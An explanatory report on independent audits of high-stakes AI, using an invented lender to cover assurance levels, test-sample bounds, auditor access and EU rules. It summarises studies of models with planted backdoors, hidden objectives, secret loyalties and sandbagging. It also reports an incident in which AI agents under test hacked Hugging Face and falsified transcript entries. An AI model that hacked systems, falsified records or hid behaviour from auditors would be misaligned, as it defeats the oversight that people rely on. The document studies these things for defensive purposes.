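# Third-Party Audits of Training Data and Decision Logic in High-Stakes AI: What They Can and Cannot Verify

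## What an audit is and what kinds of claim it can test

In a third-party audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, someone independent of both the system's developer and its user checks a stated claim about the system against a stated criterion. Lenders, employers, hospitals, welfare agencies, courts and armed forces use AI to make or shape decisions about people, who can seldom see how the system works or test it themselves. Regulators and customers can often do little more. An audit gives them a reason, beyond the developer's word, to believe or stop believing what the developer says about the system.

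AI audits follow a pattern from accountancy. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015), the Malaysian edition of the international standard for assurance work outside financial statements, describes an engagement in which a practitioner gathers enough suitable evidence to state a conclusion that raises other people's confidence in the result of measuring something against criteria. Such work has four parts: a claim, a criterion, evidence and an independent auditor. The auditee is the organisation whose system the auditor examines.

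An audit can test a claim only if the claim could turn out to be false. "Our lending is fair" becomes testable once somebody sets a criterion for what would count as unfair. The choice of criterion can determine the result. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, recount an example involving COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compared false positive rates, meaning how often the tool flagged people who did not go on to reoffend, and found a higher rate for Black defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant much the same risk in each group. A later analysis of the same data upheld both findings, each by its own criterion.

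An audit's evidence must match the scope of the claim, so a fault in the whole system calls for a test of the whole system. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, list this as one of three conditions that aerospace certification places on audits. The other two are external auditors and a traceable process under a recognised standard. They searched 4,259 documents for AI audits that examined the system around the model as well as the model itself, and found 58. Nearly two-thirds of those proposed an approach rather than applying an existing one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites a growing literature in which researchers argue that evidence about a model is credible only if outsiders can scrutinise it independently of the developer. It also cites field surveys showing that auditors lack shared standards, tools and protections.

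### A lender and six claims

An invented online lender, used here as an example, holds records of 200,000 past personal loans. Each record lists what the lender knew when the customer applied (income, existing debts, time in the current job, postcode) and whether the customer later repaid or fell three months behind. That outcome is the label, which the lender wants to predict. The records and their labels together are the training data. A computer program runs through them many times and adjusts a set of numbers, called weights, until a formula built from those numbers predicts the labels about as well as it can. The finished formula is the model. It uses a new applicant's details to estimate their chance of default, and the lender refuses anyone above a cut-off of, say, 10 per cent.

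This is a high-stakes decision because a refusal can leave someone without a car and, as a result, without a job. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) uses a related term from a 2022 White House document, "sensitive domains", for settings where a decision can materially harm people or their rights. Examples include health, employment, education, criminal justice and personal finance.

The lender makes six claims about its model:

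1. The lender obtained its data lawfully.
2. The developer trained the model on these data and on no others.
3. The data suit the decision. Records of past borrowers have to be a sound guide to the people who apply now.
4. The model does not decide by race or by a proxy for race. A proxy is a variable that stands in for another, as a postcode can where neighbourhoods are segregated.
5. The model's error rates and approval rates are acceptable, by limits that someone has fixed beforehand.
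6. The model that the auditor examined is the model now in service.

Each claim needs its own evidence, and an auditor who has confirmed one may know very little about the others. Farley and Lansang imagine a regional insurer that advertises the fairest rates possible. Their auditor runs a set of test applications and finds that customers in certain parts of town get consistently higher quotes. The test applications provide evidence about results but don't show the cause. The auditor finds the cause only after getting access to the insurer's systems, which use old data from a time when those areas had many young drivers and more accidents.

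### Audits and their relatives

In *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a non-profit in Washington, Bogen (2025) found that people in the field often use the terms auditing, impact assessment, red-teaming, evaluation and assurance interchangeably. The differences matter to anyone who has to rely on the result.

In an internal review, the lender's staff check its own model. They can usually see far more than an outsider, which Bogen considers an advantage for finding and fixing problems, but they work for the organisation whose claim is in question.

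"Evaluation" is a broader term than "audit". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable AI, uses it for any activity that measures or analyses a system's properties, and reserves "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. An engineer who runs the lender's model on 10,000 old applications and reports how many defaults it missed has done an evaluation, but has not judged whether that number is acceptable. An independent auditor can turn the number into audit evidence by comparing it with a limit.

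Red-teaming is adversarial testing, in which people try to make the system fail. Bogen points out that it serves different aims. Discovering unforeseen harms requires a broad group of testers with few restrictions, whereas checking whether a particular safeguard holds may require specialists and a fixed protocol. Both can supply evidence for an audit. But a red team without a stated claim to test is only exploring, and its report cannot establish that the lender's model passed any test.

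According to Computer Weekly, the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation used "impact assessment" for work that anticipates a system's effects on equality, human rights, data protection and the environment, and "impact evaluation" for the same exercise done after the fact. The lender might write an impact assessment before it has a finished model to examine.

Certification means issuing a certificate, usually based on an audit, and it is important to check what the certificate covers. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), the standard ISO/IEC 42006:2025 specifies who may audit and certify AI management systems, which are an organisation's policies and procedures. The lender could hold a certificate for its management system while its model turned away thousands of good customers. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026)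 describes some newer proposals for independent verification organisations to certify models against specific claims or requirements, which would come much closer to an audit.

Advising a company is different from auditing it. ISAE 3000 excludes consulting from assurance work and lists self-review among the threats to an accountant's objectivity. By that standard, the insurer example goes wrong in its second half, where the auditor designs the remedy and adds new controls to the company's systems, and later audits include compliance checks. If the same auditor does those checks, they are partly reviewing their own work.

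Researchers also use "audit" in a narrower sense, to mean probing a system's outputs with varied inputs. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) quotes a description of this method as well suited to gathering evidence of unlawful discrimination. It could test some of the lender's claims, but it cannot show whether the lender had a right to its records.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants call the degree of confidence in an auditor's conclusion "assurance". The text from the Malaysian Institute of Accountants distinguishes two levels of it by how far the auditor reduces engagement risk, the risk of passing a claim that is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, for example, that the lender obtained its data lawfully in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts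 a greater risk, and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests the claim is wrong. A report that "nothing came to our attention" is therefore much weaker than a positive opinion, though a hurried reader may mistake it for one.

Limited and reasonable engagements differ in what the auditor does. To assess the lawfulness of the data in a limited engagement, the auditor might interview the lender's staff, read the supplier contracts and check whether the quarterly record counts seem plausible. In a reasonable engagement, the auditor would probably also trace a sample of records back to their sources, test the controls that should keep unlicensed data out, and write to the suppliers asking them to confirm what they sold.

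Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, because auditors test selectively, internal controls have limits, and much of the evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. The standard treats the level of assurance as a matter of professional judgement that ordinarily cannot be quantified. It also holds that a criterion too vague for reasonable assurance is too vague for limited assurance, even though limited assurance requires less work.

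Brundage and colleagues distinguish error from deception. Their four AI Assurance Levels run from a check of one system, typically over a few weeks, to continuous verification that could catch a company actively trying to mislead its auditors. Audits at the two lower levels may find honest mistakes but are less likely to find fraud. In January 2026 they judged that only the lowest level was achievable immediately, and that the highest might be achievable in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. The levels are meant for frontier AI companies, but the lender's auditor faces a smaller version of the same problem. If the lender hands over doctored training records, the auditor will confirm a false claim even if every calculation is correct.

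### Showing a flaw and showing its absence

Suppose the auditor tests the claim about race and proxies by submitting two applications that are identical except for the postcode. If the lender's system approves one and refuses the other, that single pair proves that the postcode can change a decision. Showing that it acts as a proxy for race takes further evidence about who lives where. If both applications get the same answer, the result covers only that pair, and another pair among the millions of possible applications may still get different answers.

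A single case can prove that a flaw exists, but to argue that a flaw is absent, an auditor has to reason from the system's structure or test a sample of cases.

An auditor who can read a model's structure can prove that a property holds for every input, including applicants nobody has tested. If the lender's model is a simple points formula with no term for postcode, the postcode cannot affect the score. If income has a positive weight and appears nowhere else in the formula, a higher income can never lower the score when all else is equal. Each proof covers only the property in question. A formula without a postcode may still include time at the current address, which may correlate with race. The proof also applies only to the formula the auditor examined, which may not be the one the lender uses.

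Sampling gives a bound instead of a proof. Let the true failure rate be p, and let the auditor run n independent tests. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor asks how high p could be before an unbroken run of passes became a one-in-twenty surprise:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Under this "rule of three", if n independent tests produce no failures, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. So 3,000 tests without a failure support a claim of "below 0.1 per cent", while 300 support only "below 1 per cent". The 95 per cent describes the method. If the true rate were 0.1 per cent or more, 3,000 tests would produce no failures at most about one time in twenty.

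Drug regulators rely on the same rule for side effects that never appeared in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is. This happens because 3/n is an upper limit, not an estimate. If none of 300 patients develops liver failure, the upper limit is 1 per cent, though the true rate may be one in a million.

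Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to safety tests of AI models. AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 prompts, and a run with no failures supports an upper bound of 0.57 per cent on the failure rate. The table gives Kaur's figures for how many clean tests it takes to rule out a given failure rate, and how often a system with that rate would pass all 520.

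| True failure rate | Clean tests needed (95% confidence) | Chance of passing all 520 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 94.9% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 99.5% |

Each tenfold cut in the rate requires ten times as many tests. This is practical for some questions, because the lender can run hundreds of thousands of old applications through its model. Where an expert has to judge every answer, as with medical scans, the testing quickly becomes unaffordable.

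A single failure does not always outweigh a clean record. One unlawful record disproves the claim "The lender used no unlawful records", but one wrongly refused customer does not disprove "The model wrongly refuses fewer than 1 in 100 good customers". Kaur's formulas illustrate this with 520 tests and two candidate failure rates, 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent. The higher rate predicts about five failures and the lower between two and three, so a single failure favours the lower rate. A clean run favours it more strongly, by a factor of about 14. A clean run is weaker evidence when failures are rarer. If the candidate rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, it shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3, while one failure shifts them towards the higher rate by about 1.5.

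An auditor can also learn more from finding no flaw if the search is more skilful. Kaur considers a red-team campaign that finds the flaw nine times in ten when the system is unsafe and one time in ten when it is acceptably safe. If the campaign finds nothing, the odds that the system is acceptably safe rise ninefold. A fixed list of tests would need roughly 4,400 clean results to raise the odds as much, if an unsafe system fails 0.1 per cent of tests and an acceptably safe one fails 0.05 per cent. The campaign's detection rates are illustrative, and a real auditor would have to measure them, for instance by first trying the search on a model with a known flaw. Kaur found that almost no laboratory reports such a figure.

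All of these bounds depend on how the auditor chose the tests. Suppose the 3,000 test applications are 120 invented customers with 25 small variations each. If variations on the same customer tend to pass or fail together, even with a correlation as weak as 0.1, the usual correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.4. The 3,000 tests then provide about as much evidence as 880 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1 to about 0.34 per cent. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide, but there is no doubt that such correlation raises the bound.

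The auditor must also be able to recognise a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking of any trial that reports no side effects how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part and for how long. The lender's wrong refusals are hard to recognise because refused applicants never get the chance to repay, so the loan records don't show the errors.

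The most demanding assumption is that the tests resemble real use. Kaur shows that finding no failures in one population of inputs places no upper limit on the failure rate in another, unless something links the two. If the auditor's 3,000 applications all describe salaried employees, the audit can find no failures even though the model fails on every self-employed applicant. If a fifth of real applicants are self-employed, the lender's actual failure rate is then 20 per cent. Such mismatches are fairly common in practice. Kaur compared two standard sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found the test prompts at least three times as similar to one another as to the real queries, though such sets imitate attackers rather than ordinary users.

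A good match can also weaken over time. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that tests before deployment cannot fully anticipate how a system will behave as its data and users change, so they propose that auditors keep estimating the risk of a violation for as long as the system runs. For the lender, a bound that held for last spring's applicants may fail after a recession changes who needs a loan.

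## What the auditor is allowed to see

An auditor's access limits which of the lender's six claims the audit can check. Auditors tend to ask for more access than companies want to give, so it matters how much more they could verify with it.

### Four kinds of access

Suppose the lender's model is a neural network, which turns an application into a score in several steps, or layers. Each layer produces a list of intermediate numbers, called activations, from which the next layer computes its own. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box access. For the lender they would look roughly like this:

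| Access | What the lender provides | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | A portal that takes applications and returns decisions | Run test sets, change one detail at a time, look for failures by trial and error |
| Grey-box | The portal, plus the raw score behind each decision or some of the activations | See how close a case came to the cut-off and use that to steer the search |
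| White-box | The model itself, with its weights, activations and gradients | Calculate which inputs would make it fail, study its internal workings, train it further |
| Outside-the-box | Loan records, code, design documents, internal test results, staff time | Trace a fault to its source, check the lender's rights to the data, aim tests at what the lender neglected |

Gradients measure how much the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples.

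An auditor can have outside-the-box access without the other three kinds, and vice versa. Even with full white-box access, an auditor can't tell from the model whether the lender bought its records lawfully, because the weights don't record contracts. An auditor who has every document but can't run the model can't test any of its decisions.

Casper and colleagues also describe an arrangement they call de facto white-box access, in which auditors can run any analysis they like on the model but cannot copy its weights. Much of the argument about safeguards depends on whether companies can offer this in practice.

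### The case against black-box audits

When Casper and colleagues wrote, outside audits of the leading commercial models had, as far as the public knew, relied on black-box access and a little documentation. Some companies wanted to keep it that way. Google, lobbying the European Union in 2021, maintained that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, and gave input and output testing as its example. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. Their own argument has seven premises:

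1. Nobody can try every input. Testers pick the ones they think relevant, and so miss failures that ordinary tests don't trigger, such as a backdoor, a planted behaviour that only a particular input sets off.
2. Outputs come from the whole system at once. If a filter removes bad answers before the tester sees them, the tester cannot judge the model behind it.
3. A developer who knows the tests can correct the answers to those tests and leave the underlying flaw alone.
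4. Explanations that auditors build from outputs alone are often wrong about causes, and when a language model explains its own answer, the explanation tends not to match how it reached it.
5. Access to the inside allows stronger searches. An auditor with gradients can calculate a damaging input where an outsider has to guess, and fine-tuning on a few examples can bring back a harmful ability that the developer thought it had removed.
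6. Material around the model reveals things that neither outputs nor weights can. Researchers who examined widely used training sets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.
7. Developers can grant this access without the model ever leaving their servers.

Casper and colleagues conclude that white-box and outside-the-box access allow substantially more scrutiny, and that readers can't interpret an audit report unless it states what access the auditors had. They don't claim that access guarantees a good audit.

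The premise about untried inputs is hard to dispute, because an auditor can test only a sample of them. Reading the model's structure is a less certain remedy. It can prove that a flaw is absent from a simple points formula, but Casper and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to analyse large networks so thoroughly. They give the example of an auditor checking whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be strong evidence that the chatbot doesn't adjust its answers to the user's politics. In practice, though, the auditor can only show that the classifiers they tried failed to find the signal.

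White-box methods allow stronger searches, but outsiders can sometimes benefit from them without the company's consent. Several of the most effective attacks on closed models came from researchers who ran a white-box search on an openly available model and then found that the same inputs worked on the closed one. Casper and colleagues rightly take this as evidence of the power of white-box methods.

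### Measuring what access buys

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure how much audits improve with greater access. They compared access with two other resources, the number of queries and the auditor's computing power, in simulated audits whose right answers they already knew. A probe, a small neural network trained for one audit task, acted as the auditor. They varied the number of queries the probe learned from, its size, and how much of the audited model it could see. Access started with the output alone, then added the raw score, then the layers one by one from the output back towards the input. They ran each combination 64 times.

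Their fairness task asks how far apart a model's average predictions are for two groups:

gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

A lender that approves 70 per cent of one group and 55 per cent of another has a gap of 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data with five inputs, one of which indicated group membership, and pushed some towards large gaps and others towards small ones. A probe then estimated each classifier's gap from between 4 and 100 queries and their answers. A larger probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and for probes of reasonable size, more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

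Elementary statistics would predict something like this. The gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so the auditor can estimate it from outputs alone, and the main problem is sampling error. Suppose the lender's auditor submits 100 applications, 50 from each group. The standard error, or typical size of the mistake, in the estimated gap is √(0.7 × 0.3/50 + 0.55 × 0.45/50), or about 10 percentage points, which is too large to be much use when the gap is 15 points. With 10,000 applications, it falls to about 1 point. Having the weights would help here mainly by letting the auditor run as many applications as they liked.

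But an audit of this kind assumes that the answers are genuine. In the manipulation task, the auditor submits one input and the developer sometimes returns the model's response to a different one. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 more classifiers and paired the honest response to each query with a false one, taken from the nearest input that the model classified the opposite way with similar confidence. They then measured how well the probe could tell the two apart using AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen false response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

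When the probe saw only yes-or-no predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of its size or number of queries. Adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, averaged over the different amounts of data and computing power. Adding the layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. Goyal and colleagues think it plausible that the layer nearest the input keeps details that later layers lose. With all these additions, the average reached only about 0.7, though it includes probes trained on a single query per model. Beyond roughly 100 queries per model, more data made little difference.

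Taken with the fairness result, this should worry anyone who relies on outputs alone. A dishonest lender could give its auditor a balanced but false set of approvals, and the auditor would correctly calculate a small gap from them. So a fairness audit may need deeper access to protect against deception, even though the calculation itself doesn't require it. The simulated cheat was also fairly simple, since the developer passed off real activations from another input. A more determined developer might invent activations.

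For lie detection, Goyal and colleagues used four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. They took transcripts from Liars' Bench, a collection of model replies labeled for honesty. A user asks whether a statement is true, and a separate instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

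Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each layer beyond it added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.92 with that one layer and 100 transcripts, compared with 0.90 with no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts. So thirty times as much data nearly made up for the missing layer, and on Mistral, one of the four models, it could make up for it entirely. With both the layer and 3,000 transcripts, the probe scored 0.98.

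Those scores apply to the kind of lie the probes were trained on. Goyal and colleagues also tested the probes on lies that arose in other ways, such as when a model denied knowing the answer to a question from a user who had announced a harmful purpose. When the probes used every layer and the most training data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the unfamiliar ones. On one type it fell to about chance, with 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral. Adding training transcripts tended to make the results slightly worse. The probes may partly have learned to recognise the instruction to deceive, which can be absent when a lie has another cause. An AUROC of 0.99 on familiar lies is therefore not enough evidence for an auditor to declare a model honest.

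These results support Casper and colleagues' argument when the concern is deception, but they are evidence against any general rule that more access makes a better audit. Much of the argument remains untested because the probes did not include gradient-based attacks, fine-tuning or access to training data, and two of the three tasks used toy classifiers. Another method might do better with the same resources, so the scores are best treated as a minimum.

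### Looking for something nobody has named

Goyal and colleagues knew what their probes should detect, but auditors may have to search without knowing. In an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues described in 2025, four teams investigated a language model trained to pursue a hidden objective, without being told what it was. Three of the four identified the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues report that the successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only send queries through an API, the interface that lets outside software use a model. One failed team is thin evidence, and because the successful teams had both weights and training data, the result doesn't show which of the two mattered.

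Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They made 56 versions of a language model, planted one of 14 behaviours in each, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each version, using different tools in different runs, and ended each run with ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

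The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs when it used only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It was a black-box tool that used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue. Tools that read or altered activations did worse. They raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on some of the models that were easier to audit, but one that pushed the activations towards honesty cut the overall rate to 22.3 per cent.

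This counts against the view that white-box access is the main thing auditors lack, but less strongly than it first appears. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often underused a good tool or could not separate useful evidence from noise, and a stronger investigator than the Claude Haiku 4.5 model they used might do better. None of the tools showed the agent any training data. The most successful method also required feeding the model raw text without the usual chat format, which users of a public chat window cannot do, so there are evidently different levels of black-box access too.

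Two other experiments point to the same difficulty. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team to identify which of five models were hiding their abilities, and widened the team's access in two phases. The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), black-box audits missed a planted loyalty unless the auditors knew whom it served. Outside-the-box material might supply that sort of clue.

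### Access by agreement

Outside the laboratory, auditors mostly get the access they can negotiate. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then invited three researchers to investigate, two from METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) and one from Redwood Research (an AI safety group). They set out to answer questions and had no criterion to test against, so this wasn't strictly an audit. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually full account of the terms of their access.

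OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. OpenAI also set the period covered, which left out related events before and after it. It could redact any non-public information except a high-level description of the scope and terms. The researchers' private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 raw excerpts in the public one. The researchers took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

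The researchers were to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data, for a total of six days. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received a broader set of 1,196, which overlapped with the first and brought the total to about 1,300. They could request more data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either.

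Even so, the records had problems that more access would not have fixed. The agents had falsified some entries in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts. Every case the researchers found was small and easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler ones. There was also too much to read, so they had to give most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a small part in the incident. Those agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and the researchers could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

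METR's researchers faced a further pressure because they knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Any auditor who needs an invitation is likely to feel similar pressure.

### Access by right in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, which does not cover military systems, gives certain examiners access whether or not the company agrees. How much this matters depends first on which systems are subject to outside examination.

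A provider must show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. Article 43 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems do this assessment themselves. These include systems for credit, hiring and education, so the invented lender could certify its own model. Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the main exception. Their providers need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated, unless they have fully applied the official technical standards. AI inside a product such as a medical device goes through that product's approval procedure, which often involves a notified body.

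Three sets of provisions govern what examiners may see. *Annex VII* (European Commission) covers access by notified bodies, *Article 74* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers access by the national authorities that police the market, and *Article 92* (European Commission) covers access to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

| Examiner | What it may see | What needs special grounds |
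|---|---|---|
| Notified body | Technical documents, the provider's premises and, where necessary, all training, validation and test data | The model and its parameters, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient |
| National market authority | Documents and the same data sets, where necessary | Source code, if the authority needs it to judge conformity and other checks have failed or fallen short |
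| The Commission, for general-purpose models | The model through an API or other technical means, and its source code | The evaluation itself, which requires either gaps in the information already supplied or a systemic risk to investigate |

For high-risk systems, then, a notified body gets access to the data first and the inside of the model last. That order suits claims about whether the data are lawful and suitable, but it works less well against a provider that substitutes its answers. Goyal and colleagues simulated a substitution that outputs alone could not expose. A notified body might therefore find nothing wrong by other means and never have a reason to ask for the parameters. It is allowed to run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it, but these help only if it can be sure which system is answering.

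The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models go much further. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may extend to the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and everything the company's own employees can reach. The Commission may also require the company to stop logging what the examiners do, which directly addresses the worry that developers will learn the tests and adjust to them.

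Little of this helps with the lender yet, because the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit assessment, will not apply until 2 December 2027. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, the National Law Review reports. For AI embedded in products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing associations. If the lender is a regulated financial institution, its financial supervisor will hold the powers in Article 74 from December 2027. None of these provisions gives access to an auditor hired by the lender or to an independent researcher, so both still have to negotiate for it.

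### Trade secrets, privacy and theft

Companies have good reasons to hesitate before giving auditors access. The lender's 200,000 records reveal people's debts and incomes. A rival who obtained the weights could run the model without paying to develop it, and a stolen copy of a more capable model might help someone do serious harm.

Black-box access already carries some of these risks. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people with ordinary query access worked out characteristics of a model, extracted training data or used its answers to train a competitor. The fair comparison is therefore between the risks of deeper access and those companies already accept whenever they sell a service.

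One safeguard is to have auditors work in a secure room at the company, on its machines, and take no copies away. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. The lender's auditor could search the loan records in such a room and take away only totals, which would address much of the privacy objection.

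Remote access can also work. In one proposal that Casper and colleagues describe, auditors develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, then submit them to be run on the real ones, so they never handle a customer's record. Someone must still run the tests faithfully, a problem that secure hardware and cryptographic proofs may eventually ease. Simply withholding the weights isn't a reliable way to protect them. A small subset would probably reveal little, whereas certain internal calculations could let an auditor reconstruct weights that the company never shared. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest that developers should be able to object to particular requests and have someone rule on the objections.

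Confidentiality terms cover what auditors remember after an audit. Financial auditors have long worked under non-disclosure clauses that carry penalties, and the EU's implementing regulation requires the Commission's outside experts to keep business secrets and maintain security protocols. Casper and colleagues suspect that auditors may leak less than employees, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another. Brundage and colleagues propose showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on site, and using AI-written summaries for material too sensitive to share directly. METR's experience with AI analysis gives auditors reason to be wary of relying on a summary whose source they cannot check.

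When an audit report is redacted, readers may not know what the company removed. METR and OpenAI addressed this with a statement at the top of the report that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. Any confidential audit could include a similar statement while revealing almost nothing about the company's secrets.

Staged access starts with the least revealing material and opens more when the auditor can show a need. The findings of Goyal and colleagues give some idea of where to set the stages. A company whose auditor is looking for familiar kinds of lie might share activations from the last hidden layer and withhold the rest. For detecting substituted responses, the layer nearest the input also mattered. With the reply text alone, their lie detector scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule calibrated on one model may not fit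 another.

It also matters who decides when the auditor gets the next stage of access. The researchers at OpenAI noticed that their first set of transcripts was incomplete, said so in their drafts, and got the broader set because OpenAI chose to provide it. A lender could refuse, and its auditor would then have to report the gap or decline to give an opinion.

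## Where the training data came from

The hypothetical lender first claims that it obtained its data lawfully. An auditor tests this by examining the data's provenance, the record of where the data came from, who handled them and on what legal terms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes provenance from lineage, the narrower record of what happened to the data as they moved through a system. For example, lineage would show that someone converted weekly incomes to monthly ones, but only provenance covers whether the lender had any right to the income data.

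Provenance doesn't establish data quality. Loan records that a lender bought lawfully might be full of errors, and records an employee stole from a rival might be accurate. Provenance also doesn't establish composition, meaning which data the developer trained the model on. The lender could have flawless documentation for a file it never used.

### Following a record back to its source

Suppose that 140,000 of the lender's 200,000 records describe its own past customers, and that it bought the other 60,000 from a data broker, a company that collects and sells information about people. The auditor first asks for an inventory of every source. The broker's entry should include the contract, the number of records, the dates of collection and the legal ground for using the records, such as consent. The dates matter because if the broker only began asking people for permission to sell their data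 in 2024, its records from 2021 need another legal ground.

The auditor then traces how the lender changed the data. The lender may have removed duplicates, filled in missing incomes and merged the two sets. If 60,000 records arrived from the broker and 57,500 went into the merged file, a log should account for the other 2,500.

A digital fingerprint can show whether a file has changed. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into a 64-character string, and changing one digit in the file produces a completely different string. If the broker recorded the fingerprint on delivery, the auditor can compute it again from the lender's copy. A match means the lender has the file the broker sent, but it doesn't show that the broker had the right to send it.

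Several published standards cover parts of this record. A datasheet answers set questions about why and how a dataset was collected, what it contains and what it is for. SPDX provides standard names for licences, and CycloneDX lists a product's components, including its models and their licence obligations. *SetGo* (2026) describes a tool for scientific datasets that checks licences against the SPDX list and records each file's fingerprint, each processing step and who carried it out. Such software can catch a missing or unrecognised licence, but it can't check whether the person who entered the licence had the right to grant it.

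To check where training data came from, an auditor has to trace at least a sample of records to their original source. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) describes how Adrian Barnett, a medical statistician, did this with a collection of photographs on the data-sharing website Kaggle. Researchers had used the collection to train models to detect strokes. A reverse image search matched four of the photographs to an old paper in a Canadian dental journal. Many of the pictures showed people with Bell's palsy, a different cause of facial paralysis. Several of those from the journal seemed to show a child, and Barnett thought the consent given for them had never been meant for this use. Kaggle did not act when Barnett told it that the data were nonsense, but it removed them after the journal complained about copyright.

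Tables of numbers are much harder to trace because a blood pressure reading has no original to search for. Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, examined two other Kaggle datasets, on stroke and diabetes. They found no information on when, where, why or how the data were collected, and couldn't establish whether the data were real. They also found 125 studies that had used the datasets to build prediction models, and evidence that doctors had used three of the models in practice.

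### Four premises behind a clean record

Suppose the auditor finds nothing wrong with the lender's records. The lender will want to conclude that its data are lawful, which takes four premises:

1. The records are complete.
2. The records are true.
3. The records match the files.
4. The developer trained the model on those files.

Tracing entries from the inventory to the training file won't show whether the inventory is complete, because the auditor will never come across a source that the lender left out. The auditor also has to pick records from the training file and look for their source in the inventory. Comparing totals helps too. If the inventory accounts for 197,000 records and the file holds 200,000, then 3,000 have no known origin. The auditor may find sources that the lender has since deleted by checking download logs and payments to suppliers, but can't find a source that left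 no trace.

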